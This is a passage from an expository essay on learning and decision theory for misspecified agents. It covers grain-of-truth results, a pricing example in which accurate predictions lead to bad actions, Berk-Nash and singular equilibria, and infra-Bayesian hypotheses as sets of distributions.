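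Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used this device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* to build a class of environments that contains the Bayesian agents who reason about that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and gave a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, which they say the earlier paper had not correctly given. Their class contains every computable strategy and an optimal strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, the play of Bayesian players who share the oracle comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, a player who finds heads and tails equally good lets the oracle choose, and its random answers make the player as unpredictable as the equilibrium requires.

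If the players don't know the game, Bayesian optimality is not enough, because an agent may judge experiments too dangerous and never discover that it is wrong. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and acts for a while as if it were true. These agents converge to approximate equilibria in any computable game, but the equilibrium may still be a bad one. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that two such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up always defecting.

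The main drawback is the need for an oracle. A program can approximate one with guesses that eventually come as close as desired to the right answers, but no one can tell at any stage how close they are. All the players must also use the same oracle, and the theory assumes they have unlimited computing time. Leike and co-authors call their solution "purely theoretical", and Wyeth and colleagues improve the theorem, but the result is still purely theoretical.

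Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use the same device in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* for agents that also predict their own actions. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so its own actions are evidence about similar agents elsewhere. A Solomonoff prior supports this inference because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates.

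These agents have a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that their play converges to a state in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs. The result still requires the oracle, with its limitations. It also requires an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about another agent's choice, which causal decision theorists reject because the choice has no effect on the copy. Even a best response to an agent's beliefs can be poor if the agent is wrong about actions it never takes.

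### Accurate predictions and bad actions

An agent's actions affect which data it sees. Suppose a seller can charge 3 or 5 for a product and considers two hypotheses about average daily sales at price p, a steep one of 12 − 2p and a flat one of 10 − p. Actual sales vary around the average with normal noise of variance 1. Each day the seller charges the price with the higher expected revenue. The true average is 15 − 2p in a busy town and 13 − 2p in a quiet one, so both hypotheses are false in both towns.

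| | Sales at price 3 | Sales at price 5 | Price with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep hypothesis | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Flat hypothesis | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Busy town | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Quiet town | 7 | 3 | 3 |

In the busy town, the flat hypothesis fits better at either price, so the seller soon charges 5 every day. From then on the flat hypothesis predicts sales perfectly. The seller earns 25 a day and never learns that a price of 3 would bring in 27.

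In the quiet town, the seller never settles on one price. At a price of 3, the flat hypothesis gains 0.5 nats a day on the steep one until the seller raises the price to 5. At 5, the steep hypothesis gains 1.5 nats a day on the flat one until the seller returns to 3. In the long run, the seller charges 5 on a quarter of days and earns an average of 19.5 a day, compared with 21 from staying at 3.

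The log-loss guarantee holds in both towns. If the seller starts with even odds, the seller's total log loss stays within 0.69 nats of the better hypothesis's loss. But the guarantee covers only predictions of sales at the prices the seller charged, so it doesn't limit the revenue lost by never trying another price.

Economists have studied both outcomes. Nyarko showed in 1991 that an agent with a wrong model can cycle between actions forever, because the data from each action make another look better (recounted in Jin, 2026, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*). In 2016 Esponda and Pouzo defined Berk-Nash equilibrium, which describes an action the agent can settle on. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that puts all its weight on the hypotheses closest, in KL divergence, to the data the action produces. Charging 5 is a Berk-Nash equilibrium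 in the busy town, but neither price is one in the quiet town.

### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

By Berk's theorem, belief concentrates on the parameters closest to the true distribution, but the theorem doesn't cover how belief divides among them when there are many. Jin proves that, under conditions that include relatively finite variance, belief concentrates on those with the smallest local learning coefficient λ. As in the derivation of the free energy, the volume of parameters near an optimum that fit almost as well as it does shrinks like t^(−λ) after t observations, so the most belief remains near the optimum with the smallest λ.

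Jin's main example is a worker with a disappointing career. The worker's ability q and circumstances c both lie between 0 and 1, and d is a threshold strictly between them. The worker observes two signals with normal noise of variance 1, whose means according to the model are q(c − d) and q(q − c). In fact both means are zero. The extra loss is

K(q, c) = ½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

This is zero in two situations. In the first, which Jin calls self-blame, the worker has no ability (q = 0) and circumstances don't matter. In the second, circumstance-blame, ability and circumstances both equal d and cancel out. Both explanations predict the same data, but self-blame holds along a line and circumstance-blame only at a single point. The parameters that nearly fit form a strip around the line, whose area shrinks like t^(−1/2), and a disc around the point, whose area shrinks like 1/t. The coefficients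 are ½ and 1, so belief moves to self-blame, whose area shrinks more slowly.

The odds shift slowly toward self-blame. With d = ½ and a uniform prior, and ignoring chance variation in the data, they are about 10 to 1 after 10,000 observations and 95 to 1 after a million. If the prior were a hundred times denser around the point, reaching any given odds would take 10,000 times as many observations. Jin's result holds for every smooth prior that is positive everywhere, but a worker who gave the exact point even a 1% prior probability would end up certain of circumstance-blame instead.

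The same calculation determines what a learner comes to believe about a mixture with too many groups. In Jin's version, an extra group adds ½ to λ if its share is zero, and ¼ for each measured quantity if it duplicates a real group. With one measurement per person, the learner comes to believe that the extra group is a duplicate, and with three or more, that it is empty. With two, the coefficients are equal, so the theorem doesn't determine which the learner will believe.

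Jin calls an action a singular equilibrium if it is the best response to some belief confined to the explanations with the smallest coefficient, and proves that an agent can settle only on such actions. Suppose the worker can pay to move to an equally unrewarding job. The worker can justify the move by blaming the new job's circumstances, so the move is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But the worker can't keep choosing it, because staying in that job shifts their belief towards self-blame, which implies that the move was a waste of money.

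Sometimes no singular equilibrium exists, and the agent cycles even though its model contains the truth. In Jin's example, the worker's current job is again uninformative, and the alternative is a management job in which the worker believes ability is a handicap. Staying in the current job leads to self-blame, which makes management attractive. There the worker learns that ability is d and returns to the original job. But the switches should become rare. Each period in management provides a fixed amount of evidence against self-blame, while the drift towards self-blame adds only about ½ log t nats over the whole record. The number of periods in management therefore grows only logarithmically with time.

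A very small error in the model can reverse the choice of explanation. Jin changes the means of the signals to q(c − d)³ and q(q − c)³, which makes small departures from the threshold almost harmless, and adds a third signal, a penalty with mean −q²(q − c)². If the true mean of the third signal is zero, the model is correct and the coefficient of circumstance-blame is 5/12, below the ½ of self-blame, so the worker blames circumstances. If the true mean is instead a small reward τ, which the model rules out, the best-fitting parameters stay the same. But squaring the gap between τ and the penalty adds a term τq²(q − c)² to the extra loss. Near the threshold, the extra loss from a mismatch between q and c then grows with the square of the mismatch rather than its fourth power. The coefficient of circumstance-blame rises to 2/3, so the worker blames ability, however small τ is.

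This is less alarming at realistic sample sizes. The new term matters only after about 1/τ² observations, and by then anyone who checked could infer the reward from the average of the third signal. Even after that, the odds for self-blame grow only like t^(1/6), so a tenfold increase requires a million times as much data.

### Sets of distributions as hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, drops the requirement that a hypothesis describe everything. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions. The agent finds each course of action's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then picks the course of action for which this minimum is highest. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least that minimum.

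Kosoy's example is a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits are a mystery. Suppose 80% of even bits and a third of odd bits are 1. A Bayesian learner has two hypotheses. One is right about the even bits but puts the odd bits at 50%, which costs it 0.057 nats per pair. The other puts the even bits at 70% but is right about the odd ones, which costs it only 0.026. The learner becomes certain of the latter and gets the even bits wrong, because of bits it may not even care about. (The hypotheses have to disagree about the odd bits for this to happen, a condition that Kosoy's account leaves out. If they agreed, the odd bits would cancel from the odds.)

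An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions that gives each even bit an 80% chance of being 1 and leaves the odd bits open. The set then contains the true distribution. An agent that bets one unit at even stakes on each even bit being 1 is guaranteed an average gain of 0.6 units per bet, whatever the odd bits are. Filan asks why one couldn't average over the set. Kosoy answers that the average is a single distribution, so the agent would again have guarantees only for environments that its prior anticipates.

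This approach can make the agent too cautious. Under this hypothesis, it refuses every bet on the odd bits because in the worst case it would lose them all, even though betting on 0 would earn a third of a unit each time. It can do better only if another hypothesis on its list constrains the odd bits more tightly. The size of the sets is therefore a compromise. The set of all distributions is certain to contain the true one, but it guarantees only the worst possible outcome. Small sets give useful guarantees but can easily exclude the true distribution. Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption of realizability, but it still requires the true distribution to lie in one of the sets.

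Kosoy acknowledges that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule, and presents combining it with the theory of learning from rewards as the new part. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests that partial hypotheses could also solve the grain of truth problem, since Ann would no longer need a complete description of Bob. However, Kosoy told Filan that there was not yet a good solution for several agents reasoning about each other.
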